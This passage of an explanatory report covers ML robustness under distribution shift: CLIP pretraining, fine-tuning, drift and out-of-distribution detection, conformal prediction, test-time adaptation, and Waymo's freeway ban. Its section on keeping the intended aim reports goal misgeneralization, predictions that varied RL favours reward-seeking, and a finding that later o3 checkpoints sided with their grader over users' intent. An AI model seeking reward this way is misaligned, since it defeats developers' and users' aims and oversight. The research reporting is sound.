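If g is always 1 in the simulator, the best choice is k = 1, which removes the deviation in a single step. On a real motor with g = 2.2, this controller multiplies the deviation by −1.2 at each step, so the deviation grows. If the simulator instead draws g uniformly from 0.5 to 2.5, k = 0.58 gives the smallest average squared deviation after one step. With g = 2.2, this leaves 28% of the deviation (in the opposite direction) after each step, so the system is stable. With g = 1, it leaves 42%, compared with none for k = 1. A policy with memory can avoid some of this extra deviation by estimating g from its first few movements.

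In the robust reinforcement learning benchmark described earlier, training with random physics worked best under changed dynamics, but it did not keep the drawer-opening robot within its safety limit.

### Pretraining and the dispute over CLIP

A developer can also start from a pretrained model, which has already learned from a much larger and more varied dataset. This approach suits shifts that nobody can describe in advance, provided the dataset covers something similar.

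The best-known case is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. OpenAI trained it to match hundreds of millions of web images with their captions. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" and picks the closest. This requires no labelled examples of the task, and CLIP did much better than earlier models on unusual pictures, such as sketches of everyday objects.

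Researchers disagree about whether CLIP's robustness is generalization. The web is full of sketches, so CLIP may have learned from pictures like those in the tests. Fang and colleagues found in 2022 that CLIP's robustness came from the kind of data it was trained on, and that the amount of data, the captions and the loss function mattered little. In 2023 Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed training images that closely resembled the test pictures, and a model trained on the rest still did well, which seemed to support generalization.

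However, the remaining data still included at least 11 million drawings, paintings and similar images, which the researchers call renditions. In a later study, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, tried to remove the whole style. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand, trained classifiers to recognize natural images and renditions, and set the cut-offs so that 98% of the images selected for each type belonged to it. They then trained CLIP models from scratch on collections of 57 million images and tested them on cleaned test sets:

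| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million natural images and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Accuracy on renditions fell by more than half when the training data contained none. The proportional drop was about the same for collections of 4 million to 57 million images, so a larger collection of photographs is unlikely to close the gap. In the first two rows, the added variety lowered accuracy on natural images by only 0.7 points and raised accuracy on renditions by 23 points.

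Some generalization remained. The more natural images a collection contained, the fewer renditions the model needed to reach a given accuracy on renditions. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, examined what other styles contribute. They trained CLIP models on collections of comparable size and tested them all on sketches of the same objects:

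| Training images | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
| Almost only natural images | 19.5% |
| Natural images and other styles, but no sketches | 30.1% |
| The same, with sketches of other objects that are possible answers in the test | 28.1% |
| The same, with sketches of objects that are not possible answers | 36.9% |
| The same, with sketches of the tested objects too | 44.3% |

Training on clip art, paintings and other styles closed over two-fifths of the gap between the first and last rows, even though the training data included no sketches. More surprisingly, adding some sketches made the model slightly worse (third row). The researchers suspected that it had learned a shortcut, which was to assume that every sketch shows one of the objects it had already seen as sketches. When they used sketches of objects that were not possible answers, this shortcut could no longer cause errors, and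 accuracy rose. However, even the most varied training data did not enable generalization to very rough drawings that people had made in a few seconds.

Most of CLIP's advantage on drawings comes from drawings in its training data, but training on a variety of styles also helps with styles missing from that data. A user should therefore ask whether the pretraining data covered conditions similar to those of the intended use. It probably included web sketches but not images from a new X-ray detector.

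The gains are smaller for tabular data. Across five datasets, *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* reports an average worst-group score of 47.5 for TabICL, a model pretrained for tables, compared with 46.0 for XGBoost, a popular method that combines decision trees, and 44.7 for an ordinary neural network. TabICL also had the highest average score of the three.

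### Why fine-tuning can lose robustness

Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained model, which means training it further on examples of their own task, and this can make it less robust. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) tested this on five DomainBed datasets with an open version of CLIP. The model's average accuracy was 71.5% without fine-tuning, and 65.5% on the held-out domain after ordinary fine-tuning on the other domains of each dataset.

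A small model shows one way in which this can happen. Let

f(x) = v · (u₁x₁ + u₂x₂)

Suppose the right answer is x₁ + x₂ and pretraining has already found the right features, u₁ = u₂ = 1. The developer adds a new last layer v, which starts at 0.2 and should become 1. In the fine-tuning data, x₂ is always 0. Training in small steps changes v and u₁ together until their product is 1, at v = 0.79 and u₁ = 1.26. The model now fits the fine-tuning data perfectly, but u₂ is still 1, so for an input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 it outputs 0.79 instead of 1.

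One remedy is to train the last layer first and everything else afterwards. In the example v then reaches 1 while the features stay as they are, and nothing is left to correct. On DomainBed this helped only slightly, so a badly matched last layer was probably not the main cause of the loss there. Other remedies did more:

| Method | All images | Well matched before fine-tuning | Poorly matched before fine-tuning |
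|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 71.5% | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning (ERM) | 65.5% | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| Last layer first | 66.3% | 72.0% | 47.7% |
| Fine-tuning of the attention layers only | 72.7% | 78.4% | 51.8% |
| Weight averaging (MPA) | 73.6% | 79.8% | 53.0% |
| CLIPood | 78.1% | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Trained on all domains, including the tested one | 86.8% | 91.0% | 75.8% |

MPA averages the model's weights over many fine-tuning steps, excluding an initial period. CLIPood also averages the fine-tuned weights with the pretrained ones, and adds a penalty based on the relationships CLIP has learned between class names. *Preserving Domain Generalization in Fine-Tuning via Joint Parameter Selection* (2025) instead updates only selected parameters, to keep more of what the model learned in pretraining.

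The earlier example of underspecification shows why averaging the weights of linear models can help. The two models had the weights (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8). At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, where the right answer is 1, their squared errors were 0.04 and 0.64, an average of 0.34. The model with the average weights outputs 0.5, so its squared error is 0.25. This is lower than the average error of the two models but higher than the error of the better one, which nobody could have identified from the training data.

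Averaging the weights of nonlinear models can go badly wrong. Take

f(x) = max(0, ax) + max(0, bx)

The model max(ax, bx) computes the absolute value of x both when a = 1 and b = −1 and when a = −1 and b = 1, but averaging these two sets of weights gives a = 0 and b = 0, and the model then always outputs 0. Weight averaging therefore works best when the weights are close to each other, such as those from a single training run or from runs that start from the same pretrained model. It also requires running only one network, whereas averaging the outputs of ten models takes ten times the computation.

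The last two columns of the table divide the images by how well CLIP matched them with their correct labels before fine-tuning. All the methods did much worse on the poorly matched images. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly preserve what the model learned in pretraining, and that little of what it learns from the fine-tuning data carries over to new domains. Part of the difference arises because the poorly matched images were also harder for the model trained on all domains. But that model was almost 19 points ahead of CLIPood on them, compared with about 6 points on the well-matched images.

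Fine-tuning is worthwhile when pretraining has not prepared the model for the task. On photographs from wildlife cameras, accuracy was 33.2% without fine-tuning, 39.0% with ordinary fine-tuning and 50.7% with weight averaging. (The figures are all for held-out domains, so they don't show what these methods cost in accuracy on the familiar ones.)

### Keeping the intended aim

A model can also keep its skills under new conditions but use them for something its developers did not intend, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. In 2021, Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun, rewarding it for reaching a coin that always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before.

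In training, "go to the coin" and "go to the right" earned the same reward, just as two features that are always equal fit the data equally well. More varied levels, with coins in different places, would have distinguished these aims. But varying the levels can't rule out aims that earn reward on every level. For example, an agent that works out what earns reward, and does that, will score well wherever the coin is.

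Varied training could even favour such an agent. If a model makes 10,000 training attempts at one game, a trick that works only in that game can benefit from all of them. If those attempts are spread evenly over 100 games, a trick specific to one game can benefit from only about 100, while a strategy that works in every game can still benefit from all 10,000.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) turns this kind of argument into a mathematical framework that describes which pressures in reinforcement learning make a model's traits more or less common. The framework predicts that, with a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, similarly predicts that enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant by the end of training, even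 if it is very rare at the start. Both arguments require that what a model learns in one environment carries over to others.

The effect of training also depends on the motives a model starts with. Reward depends on what a model does and not on why it does it, so training can't directly separate two motives that lead to the same behaviour. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* illustrates with a simple model how a motive that is more common at the start can become even more common during training.

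The evidence from real models is mixed. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that versions of OpenAI's o3 from later in a reinforcement learning run sided more with their grader when they had learned that its criteria differed from what the users or developers wanted. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate this with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Neither experiment tested the prediction directly, which would require varying the number of environments while keeping the amount of training fixed.

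## What can be done once a system is in use?

However carefully developers train and test a system, it will be used in conditions where nobody knows how well it works. An operator can avoid using it in some of these conditions, watch for changes, have the system pass difficult cases to people, or alter the model.

### Limiting where the system works

For vehicles and robots, engineers write down the domain of use as an operational design domain (ODD), which describes the system and the surroundings it will work in, such as types of road and weather. Hodge and colleagues point out that nobody can assume a system is safe outside its ODD, and that in a complex environment it is hard to tell when the system has left it.

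California recently barred Waymo's driverless taxis from all its freeways. On 5 November 2026, three of the taxis drove into a construction closure on US 101, and a day later another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Popa (2026), in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*, reports that the ban began on 11 November and lasts until Waymo shows that its cars detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo said that the encounters on US 101 caused no injuries or collisions. It also paused freeway rides in its other markets, but still provides more than half a million trips a week on surface streets. At the end of November the cars were still off the highways, according to Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026).

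The ban covers every freeway, although the problems involved work zones and a police stop. A ban on entering active work zones would leave most freeways open, but a car would have to recognize a work zone to obey the ban, and these cars had failed to respond properly to one. Freeways are easier to avoid because they are on the map.

Operators can also widen an ODD in steps. Waymo says in *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) that it has validated its cars for rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures, and is taking the same approach to snow.

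A system can also fail inside its ODD. Hodge and colleagues describe a detector that fails to learn one traffic sign because it is rare and has too few training pictures, and another because the developers chose the training settings with the best overall score. Operators therefore need to monitor a system even where it is allowed to operate.

### What the EU AI Act requires

*Article 15* of the EU's AI Act (European Commission) makes robustness a legal duty for high-risk systems. It requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout a system's lifecycle. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in themselves or their surroundings, for example through backup or fail-safe plans. If a system keeps learning in use, its developer must reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs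 influence later inputs. The article also requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods of measurement.

None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the starting date at 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring, and at 2 August 2028 for products covered by other EU safety laws, such as many medical devices. It cites the late arrival of technical standards as one reason for changing the Act. A system on the market before the relevant date must comply only if its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private clinic could therefore keep using an older mammography program for years without its developer having to meet Article 15.

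### Drift tests

A drift test compares recent cases with a reference sample from a time when the system worked well. It can compare the inputs or the model's outputs, and neither comparison requires knowing the right answers.

By tracking how many women Google's mammography system recalled, an operator could have noticed a change after 1,000 women, long before knowing which of them had cancer. On the older British records, the system recalled 6.5% of women. At that rate, it would recall about 65 of every 1,000 new women, and between 50 and 80 in about 95% of such groups. At one of the London services, it would have recalled about 113.

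If an operator tests 100 features separately, each with a false-alarm rate of 5%, about five tests will raise an alarm even if nothing has changed. The usual remedy is to divide the 5% among the tests, but each test then needs stronger evidence to raise an alarm.

With enough data, a test will also detect changes that are too small to matter. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the old and new data in the share of cases below any given value. With 1,000 cases of each, it signals a change if the gap exceeds about 6 percentage points. With 100,000 of each, a gap of about 0.6 points is enough.

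Whether a change does harm depends partly on the model's slope. *Jacobian-Velocity Bounds for Deployment Risk Under Covariate Drift* (Landers, 2026) studies a model that stays fixed while its inputs drift. In the toy network from the beginning of this report, f(x) = 10 · max(0, x − 1), the output stays at 0 if the input drifts from 0.2 to 0.8, but rises from 2 to 8 if the input drifts from 1.2 to 1.8. The input moves equally far in both cases, so a linear model's output would change by the same amount each time.

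Landers proves that over a period of length T,

variance of the risk over time ≤ β² · (T² / π²) · average of (slope · speed)²

The slope is how much the model's output changes per unit of input change in the direction of the drift, the speed is how fast the inputs move, and β is the most the loss can change when the output changes by one unit. If β is 1 and the output moves by 0.02 a month for ten months, the standard deviation of the risk over that time is at most about 0.064. If the model is flat in the direction of the drift, this limit is 0 however fast the inputs move.

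This assumes that the loss changes only through the output. If the right answer rises while a flat model keeps giving 0, the error grows although the output doesn't change. Landers treats this kind of error as a remainder that requires labels, adaptation or a richer model. To limit the error that comes from changes in the output, developers can train a model to be flat in the directions they expect inputs to drift. In tests on an array of gas sensors, four directions that Landers estimated before deployment worked better than randomly chosen ones.

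### Detectors for single inputs

An out-of-distribution detector judges one input at a time, so that a system can stop before acting on it. Many detectors use the trained model itself, in one of two ways:

- **Confidence:** the detector flags an input if the model has little confidence in even its best answer.
- **Features:** the detector flags an input if the values in the network's last hidden layer are far from those of the training examples.

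In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that neither shows whether an input comes from a different distribution. They trained a network on pictures of cats, aeroplanes and trucks, then gave it pictures of dogs. The network had never needed to tell dogs from cats, so its features for the two largely overlapped. A common feature-based detector had an AUC of 0.537 at detecting the dogs, where 0.5 is random guessing.

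A model's confidence can be a misleading sign of whether an input resembles its training data. Confidence may be low for a familiar kind of picture because the picture is ambiguous. A model trained only on cats and dogs may also give a confident answer for an aeroplane, if the aeroplane happens to have a feature that distinguishes one animal from the other.

A better measure of distance helps, but finding one requires examples of the unfamiliar images. When Li and colleagues kept only the most useful combinations of features in four ImageNet networks, the AUC for detecting unfamiliar images rose by more than ten percentage points on average. However, the combinations that worked best for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse for others. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models, more data and training on sample outliers don't solve the underlying problem either.

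Even a perfect out-of-distribution detector would not tell operators which answers are wrong, and they may care more about that than about where an input comes from. A pedestrian detector trained in daylight may still recognize a person at night, in which case stopping the car just because the image is unfamiliar achieves nothing. Models also make mistakes on familiar inputs, which an out-of-distribution detector would not flag.

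### When detection is possible in principle

A detector usually has to learn from familiar inputs alone. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) prove in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that this can fail even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. Any finite set of examples leaves gaps, and an input in a gap could be of either kind.

Detection becomes possible if every unfamiliar input is more than some known distance from every familiar one. A detector can then accept any input within that distance of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as the number of training examples grows.

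If the familiar inputs also lie within a region of limited size, one can calculate in advance how many examples are enough, but the number may be enormous. Suppose the distance between two inputs is the largest difference in any one feature, and each feature's range is ten times the known distance. With one feature, five well-placed examples cover the whole range, but with ten features it can take 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million.

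A gap of this kind is plausible between cats and aeroplanes, but not between mist and fog, because mist thickens gradually into fog. Garov and Chaudhuri show that detection can also work without a gap if the frequency of familiar inputs varies smoothly enough, provided that familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. A change in the proportions of familiar inputs breaks that condition, but a drift test can detect such a change because it uses many cases together.

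### Changes that only labels reveal

A pure concept shift leaves the distribution of inputs as it was. Everything that the drift tests and detectors above use, including the model's confidence and its hidden features, comes from the inputs by calculation, so

probability of an alarm after the shift = probability of a false alarm before it

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate will therefore flag the shift 5% of the time, by chance. More unlabelled data cannot raise the detection rate.

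To detect a fall in accuracy, the operator needs the right answers, or labels, for some new cases. Suppose accuracy falls from 95% to 92.5%. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the operator needs about 775 labelled cases for a 90% chance of detecting the drop. If the operator labels one case in 20, the system will have handled about 15,500 cases by then and made nearly 390 more errors than it would have at 95% accuracy. Labels can also arrive late, as when a cancer that a screening program misses is not found until years afterwards.

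### Leaving some cases to people

In selective prediction, a system answers only if its answer's reliability score reaches a threshold, and a person handles the other cases. Precision is the share of the system's answers that are right, and coverage is the share of cases it answers. Raising the threshold usually increases precision and reduces coverage.

Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, calculate how many labelled cases are needed to certify a given precision. For 90% precision at 95% confidence, 29 cases are enough if the system answers all of them correctly, and 46 are needed if it makes one error. The first figure comes from the same calculation as for a test without failures.

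If the true error rate is 5%, an operator needs 179 answered cases for an 80% chance of getting the certificate. Separate certificates for 50 groups require 450 answered cases from each group. If the error rate in each group is instead 9%, just under the limit, each group needs 13,407 cases.

The researchers tried this on four kinds of system. The last three columns give the share of cases that each system could answer with a certificate:

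| System | Accuracy on all cases | 80% precision | 90% precision | 90% precision, separately for each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent that chooses software tools | 83% | 79% | 17% | 9% |
| Comment moderation | 89% | 100% | 97% | 85% |
| Skin lesion classification | 86% | 100% | 52% | 46% |
| Film recommendation | 76% | 65% | 32% | 4% |

The skin lesion classifier is right 86% of the time when it classifies every case, but certifying a precision of 90% requires leaving about half of the cases to people.

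A certificate applies only to the distribution from which its labelled cases came. Priye and colleagues tested what happens after a shift with models that sort requests to a virtual assistant by purpose. Some requests are out of scope, which means they fit none of the purposes. These made up about 6% of the original data, and the researchers raised their share to 30%:

| Response to the shift | Precision | Cases answered |
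|---|---|---|
| Keep the old threshold | 75.3% | – |
| Reweight the old data using the exact new share | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| Reweight the old data using an estimate | 86.7% | 68.7% |

This method uses importance weighting to choose the threshold. When the exact share is known, it restores the target precision of 90%, but people have to handle more than half of the requests. When the share is estimated, the system answers more requests but misses the target precision.

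In another test, the researchers left the inputs alone and turned some confident, correct answers into errors. Reweighting can't correct for this because the inputs haven't changed. With a 5% shift of this kind, fresh labels restored the system's precision to 91.3%, but it answered only 51.7% of requests. With a 10% shift, it could not certify any threshold and answered no requests. The researchers also ran a monitor that labelled 5% of the traffic and checked two signals at 40 points in time. Within 2,000 probes, it detected a 2.5% shift only 11.3% of the time, so many wrong answers would already have reached users.

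### Conformal prediction

A system that is unsure can also give several answers. Conformal prediction produces a list of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It works with any classifier:

1. Take n labelled cases that the model did not see in training.
2. Give each case an error score, such as 1 minus the model's confidence in the right answer.
3. Sort the scores and use the one in position 0.9 · (n + 1), rounded up, as the cut-off.
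4. For a new case, list every answer whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

With 99 labelled cases, the cut-off is the 90th lowest score. The guarantee requires the new case to be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every order of the 100 cases is equally likely. The new case's score is then equally likely to have any rank, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This is true even of a poor model, though its lists are longer.

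Cases are exchangeable if they come independently from one distribution. A shift can break this condition. Suppose the list contains the right answer for 92% of clear pictures and 60% of foggy ones. If 6% of pictures are foggy, the average is 90%. If half of them are, it is 76%. (The guarantee was always an average, so it never promised 90% for foggy pictures.)

In 2019 Tibshirani and colleagues published a correction for covariate shift that gives more weight to the scores of old cases whose inputs have become more common. If the weights are right, this restores the 90% coverage, but the lists are usually longer.

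Another correction, by Gibbs and Candès in 2021, doesn't require anyone to describe the shift, but the operator has to learn the right answer after each prediction. It adjusts the permitted error rate a, which starts at 0.1:

a(next) = a + g · (0.1 − m)

Here m is 1 if the last list missed the right answer and 0 otherwise, and g sets the size of the adjustment. With g = 0.01, a miss lowers a by 0.009, which tends to make the next lists longer, and a success raises it by 0.001. These changes cancel out if one list in ten misses. The long-run share of misses approaches 10% under any shift, even a concept shift. After 1,000 cases, however, the method guarantees only that the share is within about 9 percentage points of the target, and after 10,000, within about 0.9 points. It may also reach the target by listing every possible answer for some cases.

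### Adapting without labels

In test-time adaptation, the model keeps changing in use, with only unlabelled inputs to learn from. A well-known method called TENT adjusts the network to reduce the entropy of its predictions:

entropy = −(p₁ · log p₁ + … + p_k · log p_k)

where p₁ to p_k are the model's confidences in the k possible answers. Entropy is 0 if the model puts all its confidence in one answer, and it is highest if the model spreads its confidence evenly.

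Suppose a model gives a score of 3 to pictures with a pedestrian and −3 to pictures without one, and answers "yes" if the score is above 0. Its confidence in "yes" is 1/(1 + e^(−score)). Darkness lowers every score by 2, to 1 and −5. The answers are still right, but for pictures with a pedestrian, the confidence in "yes" falls from 95% to 73%. Suppose the adaptation changes only a constant b that the model adds to every score. If both kinds of picture are equally common, small steps that reduce the average entropy raise b to 2, which restores the original scores.

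If darkness lowers the scores by 4 instead, to −1 and −7, the model misses the pedestrians. Lowering b now reduces entropy for both kinds of picture, so adaptation keeps lowering it, and the model answers "no" to everything with growing confidence. In the milder case, adaptation can also go wrong if the first step is large enough to push both scores above 0, because the model will then go on to answer "yes" to everything.

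Researchers call this collapse. Minimizing entropy does not prevent it, because a model that always gives the same answer with full confidence has an entropy of 0. In *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) deliberately caused a collapse by running TENT with very large steps on slightly noisy photographs. After a few steps, the model assigned every picture to the same class.

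### An alarm for a model that changes

Schirmer and colleagues developed an alarm for such failures that compares the model's average error rate in use with its original error rate on familiar data. The alarm goes off if a lower bound on the error rate in use exceeds an upper bound on the original rate by more than a tolerance, such as five percentage points. The lower bound holds at all times simultaneously, so an operator can check it after every batch without adding to the false-alarm rate, which the researchers capped at 20%.

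The alarm needs no new labels because it relies on the model's uncertainty. Call an answer uncertain if the model's confidence in it is below some threshold. Then

error rate = share uncertain − share uncertain but right + share confident but wrong

Nobody can measure the last two terms without labels. The researchers therefore assume that the share of answers that are uncertain but right exceeds its old value by no more than the share that are confident but wrong. This gives

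error rate ≥ share uncertain now − old share uncertain but right

Suppose 4% of answers were uncertain but right on familiar data, and 30% of answers are uncertain now. If the share of answers that are uncertain but right has not grown, the error rate is at least 26%. But if two-thirds of the uncertain answers are right, and 2% of all answers are confident but wrong, that assumption fails and the true error rate is only 12%. Checking the assumption requires labels. The alarm also does not detect a pure concept shift, because the share of uncertain answers from an unchanged model stays the same.

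In the experiments, the alarm went off within 25 steps on very noisy photographs for all the adaptation methods, and did not go off on ordinary ones. It also did not go off on satellite images from later years, where the error rate rose but remained within the tolerance. It went off soon after the deliberate collapse. One reason may be that the method resets its threshold by running each updated model on the same 1,000 labelled cases from the familiar data, and a collapsed model does badly on these too.

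Uncertainty worked poorly for methods that adapt only the last layer, and a feature-based measure worked better. Schirmer and colleagues also acknowledge that the alarm may come too late for uses where a delay is much worse than a false alarm.

### Retraining and testing again

Schirmer and colleagues regard adaptation as a temporary solution, because a model may eventually perform so badly that its operator has to take it offline and retrain it. Hodge and colleagues recommend preparing for this before release with an update strategy that sets out what to do immediately after an alarm, how to assess its impact and how to fix the cause.

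A model in use can distort the data used to train its replacement. If a hospital examines only the women whom a program flags, the cancers that the program misses will be absent from the new training data, at least for a while, and the next version may learn to miss them too. Examining a random sample of the other women would reduce this problem.

A retrained model is a different function, so evidence about the old model no longer applies. Proofs hold only for the old weights, and certificates of precision and conformal cut-offs have to be recomputed on new labelled cases that were not used in the retraining. The operator has to repeat both the ordinary test and the tests under changed conditions, including conditions the old model handled well, because two training runs can score alike on familiar data and differently elsewhere.

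Before the freeway ban, Waymo had already stopped freeway rides once in 2026, in May, after its cars drove into construction zones. According to Popa, it then filed a software recall for 3,871 vehicles and resumed the rides in late July, but its cars drove into a construction zone again in November. Rare failures like these are hard to rule out by testing. As in the earlier example, a car must get through about 3,000 construction zones without a failure to show that it mishandles fewer than one in 1,000, and strictly speaking, the count must start again with each new version of the software.
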